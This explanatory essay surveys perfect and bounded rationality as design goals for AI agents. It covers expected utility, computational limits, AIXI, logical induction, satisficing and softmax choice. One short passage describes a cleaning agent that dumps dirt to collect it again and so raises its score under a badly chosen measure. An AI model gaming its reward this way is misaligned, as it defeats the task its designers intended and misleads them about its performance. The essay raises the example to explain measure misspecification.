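# Perfect and bounded rationality as design goals for AI agents, and what they mean for predictability

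## What a rational agent is, and which standards a designer can aim at

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and people are all agents. A rational agent is one whose actions do as well as possible by some stated measure of success, given the information it has. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists usually define "as well as possible" as taking the action with the highest expected utility. Outside very simple settings, no real agent can do that at every moment, so researchers have proposed other standards for designers to aim at.

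The choice of standard also affects predictability, meaning how well a given observer can foresee what the agent will do. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1978) noted in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that anyone who assumes perfect rationality can forecast behaviour by studying the situation, without ever watching the agent. Such a forecast may be wrong. To predict an agent with limited powers of calculation, the observer also needs to know something about how it decides.

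### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

Here a is the action, s ranges over its possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and u(s) is the utility of s.

A chess player is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move in a tournament where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The player thinks the sacrifice wins 50% of the time, draws 20% and loses 30%, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.60. The player thinks the quiet move wins 20% of the time, draws 70% and loses 10%, which gives 0.55, so the sacrifice is the rational choice. But if it is the last round and the player only wants first prize, which a draw would secure, then a draw is worth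 as much as a win. The expected utility is now 0.70 for the sacrifice and 0.90 for the quiet move, so the quiet move is rational, even though the position and the player's beliefs about it are the same.

The utilities in such a sum need not exist anywhere inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out three conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each:

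- Ordering: the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to it as Q.
- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, it stays so when both are diluted with the same chance of R.

For any agent that meets all three, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Maximising expected utility is therefore a pattern in choices, which an agent can show without calculating anything. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, describes a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other one. Suppose it earns a point for each clean square at each moment, and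 clean squares stay clean. No other agent with the same sensors and initial knowledge can expect a higher score, even though the robot contains no utility function. If it also loses a point for every move, the same robot is irrational, because it keeps moving between two clean squares.

Rationality is relative to the measure of success, so if the measure is badly chosen, a rational agent can score well without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a rational cleaner that earns points for dirt collected can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

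Perfect rationality does not require knowing everything. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees a friend across an empty street, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, because he had no reason to expect the door. Likewise, the chess player whose sacrifice had a 30% chance of losing can lose without having chosen badly. But ignorance does not always excuse a choice. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence of an oncoming truck, but they could have looked first, and looking had a higher expected utility than crossing blind.

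### Function, program and machine

"What the agent does" can refer to three things, and the standards make little sense until they are apart.

The agent function specifies what the agent would do after every possible history of inputs. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each history. By Russell and Norvig's count, the table for chess would have at least 10^150 rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The agent program is the set of instructions that produces this behaviour, usually in far less space. For example, engineers once looked up square roots in printed tables, and a five-line calculator program now produces the same function. The machine is the physical device that runs the program.

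The agent function depends on the machine as well as the program, because it covers what the agent does at each instant, including the instants when it is still computing and does nothing. Moving a program to a slower computer therefore changes the agent's behaviour, even though the instructions stay the same. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program that searches every line to the end of the game before picking the best move would play perfectly with unlimited time, but on an ordinary computer it would lose on time long before the search finished.

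Designers write an agent's program and sometimes choose the machine it runs on. They determine the agent function only indirectly, because it results from running the program on the machine. An outside observer, by contrast, sees the agent function's output for a few inputs, often without seeing the program.

### How the standards arose

The idea of maximising expected utility goes back at least to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Its modern form owes much to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s tied the strength of a person's beliefs to the choices they would make. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of these degrees of belief and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the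 theorem about preferences among gambles in their founding work on game theory.

Simon's doubts began in 1934 and 1935, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its public recreation facilities. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly. Their heads agreed about the programme's aims but argued constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve on each side. They couldn't do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved, and one man thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other thought of it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

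*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which Simon drafted for the RAND Corporation in 1953, proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited ability to compute. The version published in 1955 became the founding text of what Simon named "bounded rationality" two years later. In it he called for replacing the all-seeing rationality of "economic man" with one that fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He illustrated the gap with chess, estimating that eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could settle on a move in two test positions after examining fewer than 100 lines.

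In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good instead kept maximisation as the standard. He called the classical ideal type I rationality, and defined type II as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. AI researchers, meanwhile, had mostly been building programs that would find the right answer given enough time. The AI pioneer John McCarthy believed that in the field's early stages capability in principle should come before capability in practice, and Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right. But by 1995 they considered the resulting gap between theory and working systems a hindrance, and they listed properties that AI could adopt as its goal.

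### The standards, on a chess clock

Their list, with Simon's rule added, looks like this for a player with ten minutes left and twenty moves to make.

- Perfect rationality is always taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given the information received so far. The player answers each move at once with the best reply, and thinking uses up none of the ten minutes.
- Calculative rationality is eventually returning what would have been the best choice when deliberation began, however late. The player finds the strongest move in the position, perhaps years after the flag has fallen.
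- Metalevel rationality, which is Good's type II, is choosing the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, with the cost of the thinking counted. The player studies exactly those lines that repay the seconds they take, and then moves.
- Satisficing is taking the first option that reaches a preset level of acceptability. The player decides that any move that keeps an extra pawn will do, and plays the first such move that turns up.
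- Bounded optimality is running the program that does best, on average over the expected environments, among all programs the given machine can run. The player has the habits of play that score the most points against the likely opponents, out of all the habits that the same brain could carry out at that speed.

A bounded-optimal player may make a poor move in a particular game, but no other set of habits within its reach would do better overall. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, defends this shift from judging moves to judging habits. He argues that if an agent cannot calculate what it ought to do, the question of what it ought to do has no answer, and the notion of a rational action breaks down for bounded systems. One can still ask how to configure the agent so that it does best on average. Good's type II rationality was an attempt to save the notion for single decisions, but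 working out which thoughts are worth having also takes time. Designers still use the metareasoning it involves, which means deciding what to think about and for how long. They settle for approximations that need little computation, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks.

The literature uses "bounded rationality" in different senses. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) gives Russell's list but replaces the 1995 paper's "metalevel rationality" with "bounded rationality", meaning satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term for a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour that depart from the perfect ideal. The wide sense is more useful because satisficing already has a name. In that sense, bounded rationality is a family of standards for agents with limited information, time and computation, and bounded optimality is one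 of those standards.

### A description of people, or a goal for machines

Much of the work on bounded rationality is about how people choose. In one study that Simon recounts, he and a colleague looked at how executives had read a case about a troubled company. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Observation could have refuted that finding. Bounded rationality can also be a design goal, as in a rule Simon helped devise for setting a factory's production and employment levels. The rule is optimal if the firm's costs follow a convenient quadratic formula, but real costs do so only roughly, so in a real factory it is at best satisfactory. The test of such a rule is how well it works at a price the firm can afford, not whether it describes how people choose.

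Simon hoped that describing how people decide and advising them would converge, since the two are nearly the same if people are as rational as their limits permit. Russell is more sceptical about drawing lessons for machines from human behaviour. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed by experiment that people are not rational in the classical sense, but in Russell's view this leaves open what AI should aim for, because much of human behaviour may be an accident of evolution. He acknowledges that many researchers now reinterpret human errors as what a well-designed program would produce on human hardware. This interpretation depends on assumptions about the hardware and the environments the program was built for, and a researcher with enough freedom in choosing them can make almost any error look well designed.

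### How a language-model agent chooses

The agents that companies now deploy most widely are language-model agents: large language models that act through tools over many steps in pursuit of a task. The model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a score to every token, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

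p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the favourite comes up 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. To make an agent, developers wrap this process in a loop. The model's text may include a request to search the web, edit a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Recent models also produce a long run of reasoning before they act, token by token in the same way, and each later token depends on what that reasoning happens to contain.

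Two runs of the same language-model agent on the same task can proceed differently. One different token early in the reasoning may change the plan, and with it the tool results. Small chances add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps independently had a 1% chance of taking an unusual turn, about 63% of runs would contain at least one. Web pages and files may also change between runs. Even when the software always takes the top-scoring token, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The agent function of such a system gives a probability for each action, rather than the single move a deterministic chess program's would give, so an observer has to repeat the same inputs many times to learn even one row of the function's table.

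Economists and psychologists also use the softmax formula to model imperfect choosers, who pick at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's utility. A language model's scores, however, attach to fragments of text and reflect which continuations its training favoured. They need not track how good the resulting action would be for anyone. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue on similar grounds that language models can look irrational because researchers grade them by a measure other than the one that training optimised. This argument applies best to a model trained only to continue human text. It is weaker when developers have also trained an agent by rewarding it for completed tasks, because the training measure is then much closer to the one its users care about.

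## Why no real agent can be perfectly rational

No language-model agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and neither does any other real agent outside very simple settings. There are several reasons. Thinking takes time, and the world changes while the agent thinks. For many planning problems, there is probably no fast way to find the best plan. An agent that had to learn about its world from scratch, without ruling out any hypothesis, would need to compute things that no program can compute. And a perfectly rational agent would have to be certain of every mathematical theorem before anyone had proved it.

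### Thinking takes time

Russell and Subramanian state the argument from time in terms of agent functions, which specify what an agent does after every possible history of inputs. Let V(f, E) be the average utility that an agent with function f would earn across the environments E that its designer expects it to meet. The perfectly rational agent has the best function of all:

f_opt = the f that maximises V(f, E)

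A machine M can produce only the agent functions that result from running some program on M at M's own speed, a limit this definition leaves out. Russell and Subramanian call the set of these functions Feasible(M). They argue that f_opt usually lies outside it, because the next input arrives before the machine has worked out the best response to the last one.

Feasibility is much harder than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if the output comes at the right time. The exhaustive chess program can compute the best move, but Russell and Subramanian estimate that it may take 10^50 times too long. f_opt takes account of every input, including the flag that drops when the program's time runs out, but the program keeps analysing after the flag has dropped and the game has ended.

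The strength of this argument depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast the machine computes. Russell and Subramanian assert without proof that f_opt is infeasible for tournament chess on a personal computer, and it is hard to see how they could be wrong. In other settings the computing delay is negligible. Optimal control theory, which engineers use to design controllers for machinery, treats the controller as if it responded instantly, and this works well when the calculation is short and the machinery changes slowly.

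### Finding the best plan

For many kinds of planning, there seems to be no quick way to find the best action, which makes delay matter more. The evidence comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory that a problem requires grow with its size.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each step and receives one of two possible observations after each action. A complete plan specifies the first action, then the next action for each possible observation, and so on. A two-step plan contains 1 + 2 = 3 choices, so there are 2^3 = 8 two-step plans. In general, a plan of T steps contains 2^T − 1 choices, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) plans.

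| Steps | Choices in each plan | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Most long plans would not fit in a computer's memory. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, which is fewer than the number of 27-step plans.

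A problem with many candidates can still be easy if a good method skips nearly all of them. One example is a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which chance affects what happens next but the agent always sees the current state, which contains everything relevant to the future. A planner can work backwards from the last step, keeping only the best action for each state. The problem becomes harder when the agent sees only clues about the state, because the best action may then depend on the whole history of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this version is PSPACE-complete.

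P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class that it can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. NP lies between P and PSPACE and contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning with no observations is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest in NP. They also showed that, even after unlimited preparation, an agent would most likely need too much time or memory to follow an optimal policy as events unfolded.

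Working out exact probabilities is hard too. An agent's model of the world might contain 100 independent coin tosses and an alarm that sounds if the results satisfy some complicated logical formula. The probability of the alarm is above zero exactly when at least one of the 2^100 combinations satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A fast general method for computing exact probabilities would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

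These results rule out fast methods for planning under partial observation only if P ≠ PSPACE, and for computing exact probabilities only if P ≠ NP. Both conjectures are still unproven, although AI systems settled many famous open problems in 2026. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. Four days later Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs, but still treated a solution to P versus NP as only a possibility. P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, so anyone who shares Aaronson's view should think P ≠ PSPACE at least as likely.

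The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that the time needed to solve the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the number of variables, has turned out to be false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* covers the disproof, which OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026. Arguments that planning takes exponential time can no longer rely on the hypothesis, but the theorems above do not depend on it. The disproof also seems unlikely to speed up real planners. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

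Some planning problems are intractable whether or not these conjectures are true. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues showed this in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) for systems in which a short set of rules can generate an enormous number of states.

If the task has no end date, planning under partial observation can even be undecidable, meaning that no program solves every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for the question of whether any plan is worth more than a given amount. They start with a machine that reads a string of letters and moves between its internal states partly at random. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string makes it finish in an accepting state with more than a given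 probability. If each letter stands for an action, a string is a plan for an agent that learns nothing as it acts. A program that always found the best plan could determine whether such a string exists for every machine, so no such program is possible.

The theorem holds even if later rewards count for less than earlier ones (discounting). But an agent that discounts can get arbitrarily close to the best value by ignoring the distant future. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after step 44 adds up to less than 1% of the maximum total. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

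These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that solves every problem of some kind, or solves every one quickly, but the problems a particular agent meets may be easy. Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. Complexity is therefore a strong argument against a general-purpose agent that always plans perfectly, but a weaker one against perfection in a single well-understood task.

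### An agent that considers every hypothesis

So far the agent has known how its world works, including the probability of each result of each action. Most agents also have to learn this. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Roughly speaking, each extra bit of length halves the weight. After a history h of actions and observations, AIXI follows the policy π for which this sum is highest:

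Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

Here ν ranges over the environments, w(ν | h) is the weight of ν given the history h, and V(π, ν, h) is the expected reward from following π in ν from then on. This is the expected utility formula again, with possible worlds in place of outcomes.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can implement AIXI. If one could, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of that program and gives the agent no reward as long as it does what the copy does. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives it the maximum reward forever. Since this environment is itself a program, AIXI gives it some weight from the start, say, one in a million. That weight never falls, because everything that happens fits the environment exactly. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the value it expects from continuing to match the copy drops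 below a millionth of the maximum. But the environment's weight alone makes any other action worth at least a millionth of the maximum. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program implements AIXI.

A program might still be able to approach AIXI. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research. An ideal is limit computable if some program can give a provisional answer whenever someone stops it, and its answers eventually become as accurate as anyone wants, although nobody can tell when. The original AIXI is not limit computable, partly because it can be so difficult to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. The other reason is that, for an agent with no end date, the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever.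 Given a choice between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a tiny reward in a world that continues without further rewards, this AIXI takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter made their version limit computable by counting all rewards and accepting any policy within a small margin of the best.

Convergence in the limit is a weak kind of approximation. An algorithm can converge on the right prediction without getting closer at every step, so more computing may make the answer worse for a while. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses this difficulty in the theory of prediction that underlies AIXI.

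Much of AIXI's difficulty comes from considering so many hypotheses. Leike and Hutter also considered an agent that knows its environment's probabilities, which a program can calculate. They proved that near-optimal behaviour is computable for this agent if the task has an end date or the agent discounts later rewards. For such tasks, a designer can avoid uncomputability by narrowing down the hypotheses, though planning may still take far too long.

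### Certain of every theorem

Perfect rationality also demands too much of an agent's beliefs. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian (an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly) must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other theorem. In November 2026, as Aaronson mentions, Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers that had been open for more than a century. A perfect Bayesian who accepted the usual axioms would have been certain of it all along. It would also know the result of chess with best play, because that follows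 from the rules.

A perfect Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Probability theory explains how an agent should change its beliefs after seeing how a coin landed, but not how it should change them partway through calculating a digit of π, because a perfect Bayesian would already know the digit. Agents that reason about mathematics or computer programs are often partway through such calculations. The argument is weaker for a simple device that deals with a handful of propositions and can check all the logical connections between them.

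Garrabrant and colleagues replace omniscience with logical induction, a standard that a program can meet. They imagine a stock market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

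Several features of good reasoning follow from this condition. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so every price must eventually settle. If no fast program can find a pattern in the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, even though each such sentence is either true or false. The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders with limited budgets, and each day it picks prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing.

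Logical induction shows that an agent can reason well about mathematics without omniscience, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it does not choose actions or decide what to think about, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. No program can compute, for every theorem, a time after which the algorithm's probability for that theorem will stay close to 1, because such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences have proofs, and no algorithm can do that.

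### The argument from Gödel

In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a weaker argument, also from logic, that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem are obstacles to perfect rationality. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some sentences that nobody can prove or refute from them. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Citing the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reason that machines will always face problems they cannot solve, so pursuing perfect rationality is arguably futile.

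But an agent can choose well without being able to answer a question. Perfect rationality only requires the best action given the information so far, and expected utility is designed to handle open questions. If a sentence has neither a proof nor a refutation, its price in a logical inductor settles strictly between $0 and $1. An agent could use that price to decide whether to bet on the sentence.

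Practical decisions also rarely depend on whether a program will ever stop. An agent waiting for a calculation may want to know whether it will finish within the hour, and it can find out by letting it run that long. Designers can use only programs that are certain to stop, such as an exhaustive search in chess. Despite Gödel's and Turing's results, Leike and Hutter proved that near-optimal behaviour is computable in a known environment, given an end date or discounting of future rewards.

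Uncomputability limits agents, as the results on AIXI and on planning without an end date show. It also limits their beliefs, because no program can assign probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. But these conclusions come from proofs about specific tasks, and the existence of unprovable sentences does not by itself make any agent's choices worse.

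### Simple games and faster machines

Some agents do play perfectly in very simple settings, so the claim that no real agent can be perfectly rational applies only outside such settings. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the board in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so a computer can work out the best reply to every position in advance and look it up during the game. The look-up takes a moment, but nothing else happens in the meantime, so f_opt is feasible. The robot vacuum cleaner in its world of two squares is a similar case.

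Even in noughts and crosses, though, "perfect play" usually means never losing, whatever the opponent does, which is less than perfect rationality requires. A perfectly rational player who wanted to win would also prefer the safe moves that its opponent was most likely to answer badly. It would need probabilities for the opponent's mistakes, and if it had to learn them as it played, the game would become a problem of planning under partial observation.

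Russell and Subramanian recount that in 1987 Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested making perfect rationality possible by limiting the complexity of the environment, so that an agent can always find the right answer in time. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. The restriction may suit a warehouse robot on fixed routes, but it would exclude most of what people want from an agent that browses the web or deals with the public.

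Faster machines will let agents do more tasks perfectly, but they will not close the gap. To make up a factor of 10^50, a computer's speed would have to double 166 times. In the table of plans above, going from five steps to six multiplies the number of plans by more than four billion, so a brute-force planner on a machine four billion times faster could look only one step further ahead. Adding processors has limits too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even when the agent sees everything, highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve the planning problem, except when chance plays no part in it. If the environment includes other agents, their machines will also get faster. Faster machines also cannot compute uncomputable functions.

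Better algorithms are a more plausible way to close the gap than faster hardware. In November 2026 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he was running out of examples of real-world problems that would still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. This suggests the gap is already small for many well-defined tasks, such as routing and scheduling. It is weaker evidence about agents that act for a long time on partial information, because their planning problems are probably harder than anything in NP and their models of the world may be wrong.

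### The ideal as a measuring rod

Designers can still use perfect rationality to measure how well an agent does. The difference between V(f_opt, E) and the utility the agent achieves is how much it loses because of its limitations. Sometimes this loss is known exactly. For example, computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can count the mistakes a program makes in those endings.

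In other cases, an upper limit on the agent's score may be enough. Extra information cannot lower the best score an agent could achieve, and planning for an agent that sees the full state takes only polynomial time. A designer can therefore calculate the best score for an agent that sees the full state and compare it with the score of the real agent, which sees only clues about it. If the real agent scores 95% as high, perfect rationality could have added very little.

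The comparison is less precise when the ideal is uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* quotes Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction behind AIXI, calling his uncomputable probabilities "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. But researchers cannot calculate the ideal predictions, and they cannot generally tell how far an approximation is from them.

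An agent can also fall far short of perfect rationality without being badly designed, since there may be no better program for the same machine. To judge this, a designer has to compare the agent with the best program the machine can run, a standard called bounded optimality.

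## Satisficing and other targets short of the maximum

An agent that cannot find the best action in time can look for one that is good enough. Simon worked out a rule of this kind in 1955. Later researchers added rules that choose partly at random. Softmax choice gives better options a higher probability, and quantilizers pick from the better actions a trusted source would take. A designer may want such a rule because finding the best option takes too much time or computation. The designer may also distrust the goal itself, since the option that scores highest by a faulty measure may do harm.

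### Simon's rule

Simon's chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon called the dividing line the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology, and the following year he named the rule satisficing.

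One objection is that a seller should prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, because buyers often come one after another and want an answer before the next arrives. He also thought two grades could be a fair approximation when utility rises steeply up to some point and then flattens.

The rule also works when a choice involves several things that are hard to compare. A person looking for a job can set one level for salary and another for climate, and accept the first job that reaches both, without deciding how much money good weather is worth. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies part of this idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, sets a threshold for harmlessness but still makes responses as helpful as possible. It beat the best earlier method of balancing several aims by 22.3% on one dataset,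 with GPT-4 judging helpfulness.

There may be no satisfactory option. Simon suggested that the level an option must reach falls when good options prove hard to find and rises when they prove easy to find, so that the chooser eventually finds something. A more persistent chooser keeps the level the same and looks for new options instead.

When many options are satisfactory, a satisficer's choice depends on the order of its search. A chess player who sees a forced mate usually plays it without checking for others. Simon admitted that it would be very hard to predict which mate the player would choose, because no theory predicted the order in which people examine moves. An observer who knows only a satisficer's threshold can predict that the result will meet it, but often can't predict the action.

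### Where to set the level

Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. An agent with an offer of r in hand can take it or pay for one more look. The next offer is better with probability 1 − r, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. Another look is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2. The best acceptance level is the one at which this equals the cost:

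(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so r = 0.8

One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the agent looks five times on average and pays 0.10. The offers it accepts average 0.90, which leaves 0.80. Other levels do worse:

| Acceptance level | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
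| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

Satisficing is optimal in this setting. A perfectly rational agent that had to pay for each look would also take the first offer of at least 0.8. An agent that decides in advance how many offers to look at, and then takes the best of them, does best with six looks. It nets only 0.74, because it keeps paying after it has found a good offer. A designer can treat another second of thought like another look.

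The result depends on the setting. If 20 offers are available at once and looking is free, the best of them averages 0.95, while the first one above 0.8 averages only 0.90. With a deadline, no single acceptance level is right throughout. An agent that can look only three times should accept a first offer above about 0.60 and a second above 0.48, and must take the third whatever it is.

The agent also has to know what offers to expect. In an appendix on the house sale, Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected value of waiting and choosing well afterwards, but he noted that calculating it takes almost complete information about future offers. He thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust. This method needs no probabilities, but it won't generally find the best price.

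A satisficing agent with a fixed aspiration level can search forever, for example if it insists on 0.8 and no offer exceeds 0.7. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The learner scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its average payoff minus the level. If an option's average payoff is above the level, trying it raises its score, and the learner can settle on it. If every option falls short, trying any of them lowers its score, so the learner keeps switching.

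### Simple rules that beat complex ones

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones even when information and computation are unlimited. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone using it checks clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that distinguishes the two, and guesses from that clue alone. This is close to satisficing, except that the person stops searching for evidence rather than for options.

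In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as city populations and school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the data, then tested it on the other half. On the half used for fitting, multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the new half, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, although take-the-best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

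Regression lost its lead because it estimates a separate weight for every clue, and in a small sample some of those weights reflect accidents of the data. Take-the-best has less to estimate, so these accidents affect it less. Its advantage was only three percentage points and should shrink as more data make the regression weights more accurate. The advantage also depends on the environment. Take-the-best loses little if the most reliable clue outweighs all the others combined, but it ignores useful evidence if several clues matter about equally. Under this rule, no number of weaker clues can outweigh a stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore links it to theories that drop continuity, one of the three conditions behind expected utility.

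Results like these show that a simple rule can work well, but not which rule a designer should build. Russell and Subramanian made this complaint about satisficing in 1995. They acknowledged that it described many real decision-makers and that researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for some problems. But those calculations assumed a fixed agent design. In the search example, r = 0.8 is the best level for an agent that looks, compares and stops. The calculation leaves out agents that first learn which sellers make good offers, or that ask for ten offers at once. Russell and Subramanian wanted a theory for choosing among such designs as well as setting their aspiration levels.

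### Softmax choice

The softmax model of imperfect choice follows from a trade-off, as Ortega and Braun (2012) show in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their agent has a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action before the agent has thought about the decision. Thinking moves the agent to a new policy p, and the further p is from p₀, the more the agent pays. It chooses p to maximise:

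Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from the default, which is zero if the two are the same. The number β sets how cheap it is to move. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so U(a) − (1/β)·log(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives:

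p(a) ∝ p₀(a)·exp(βU(a))

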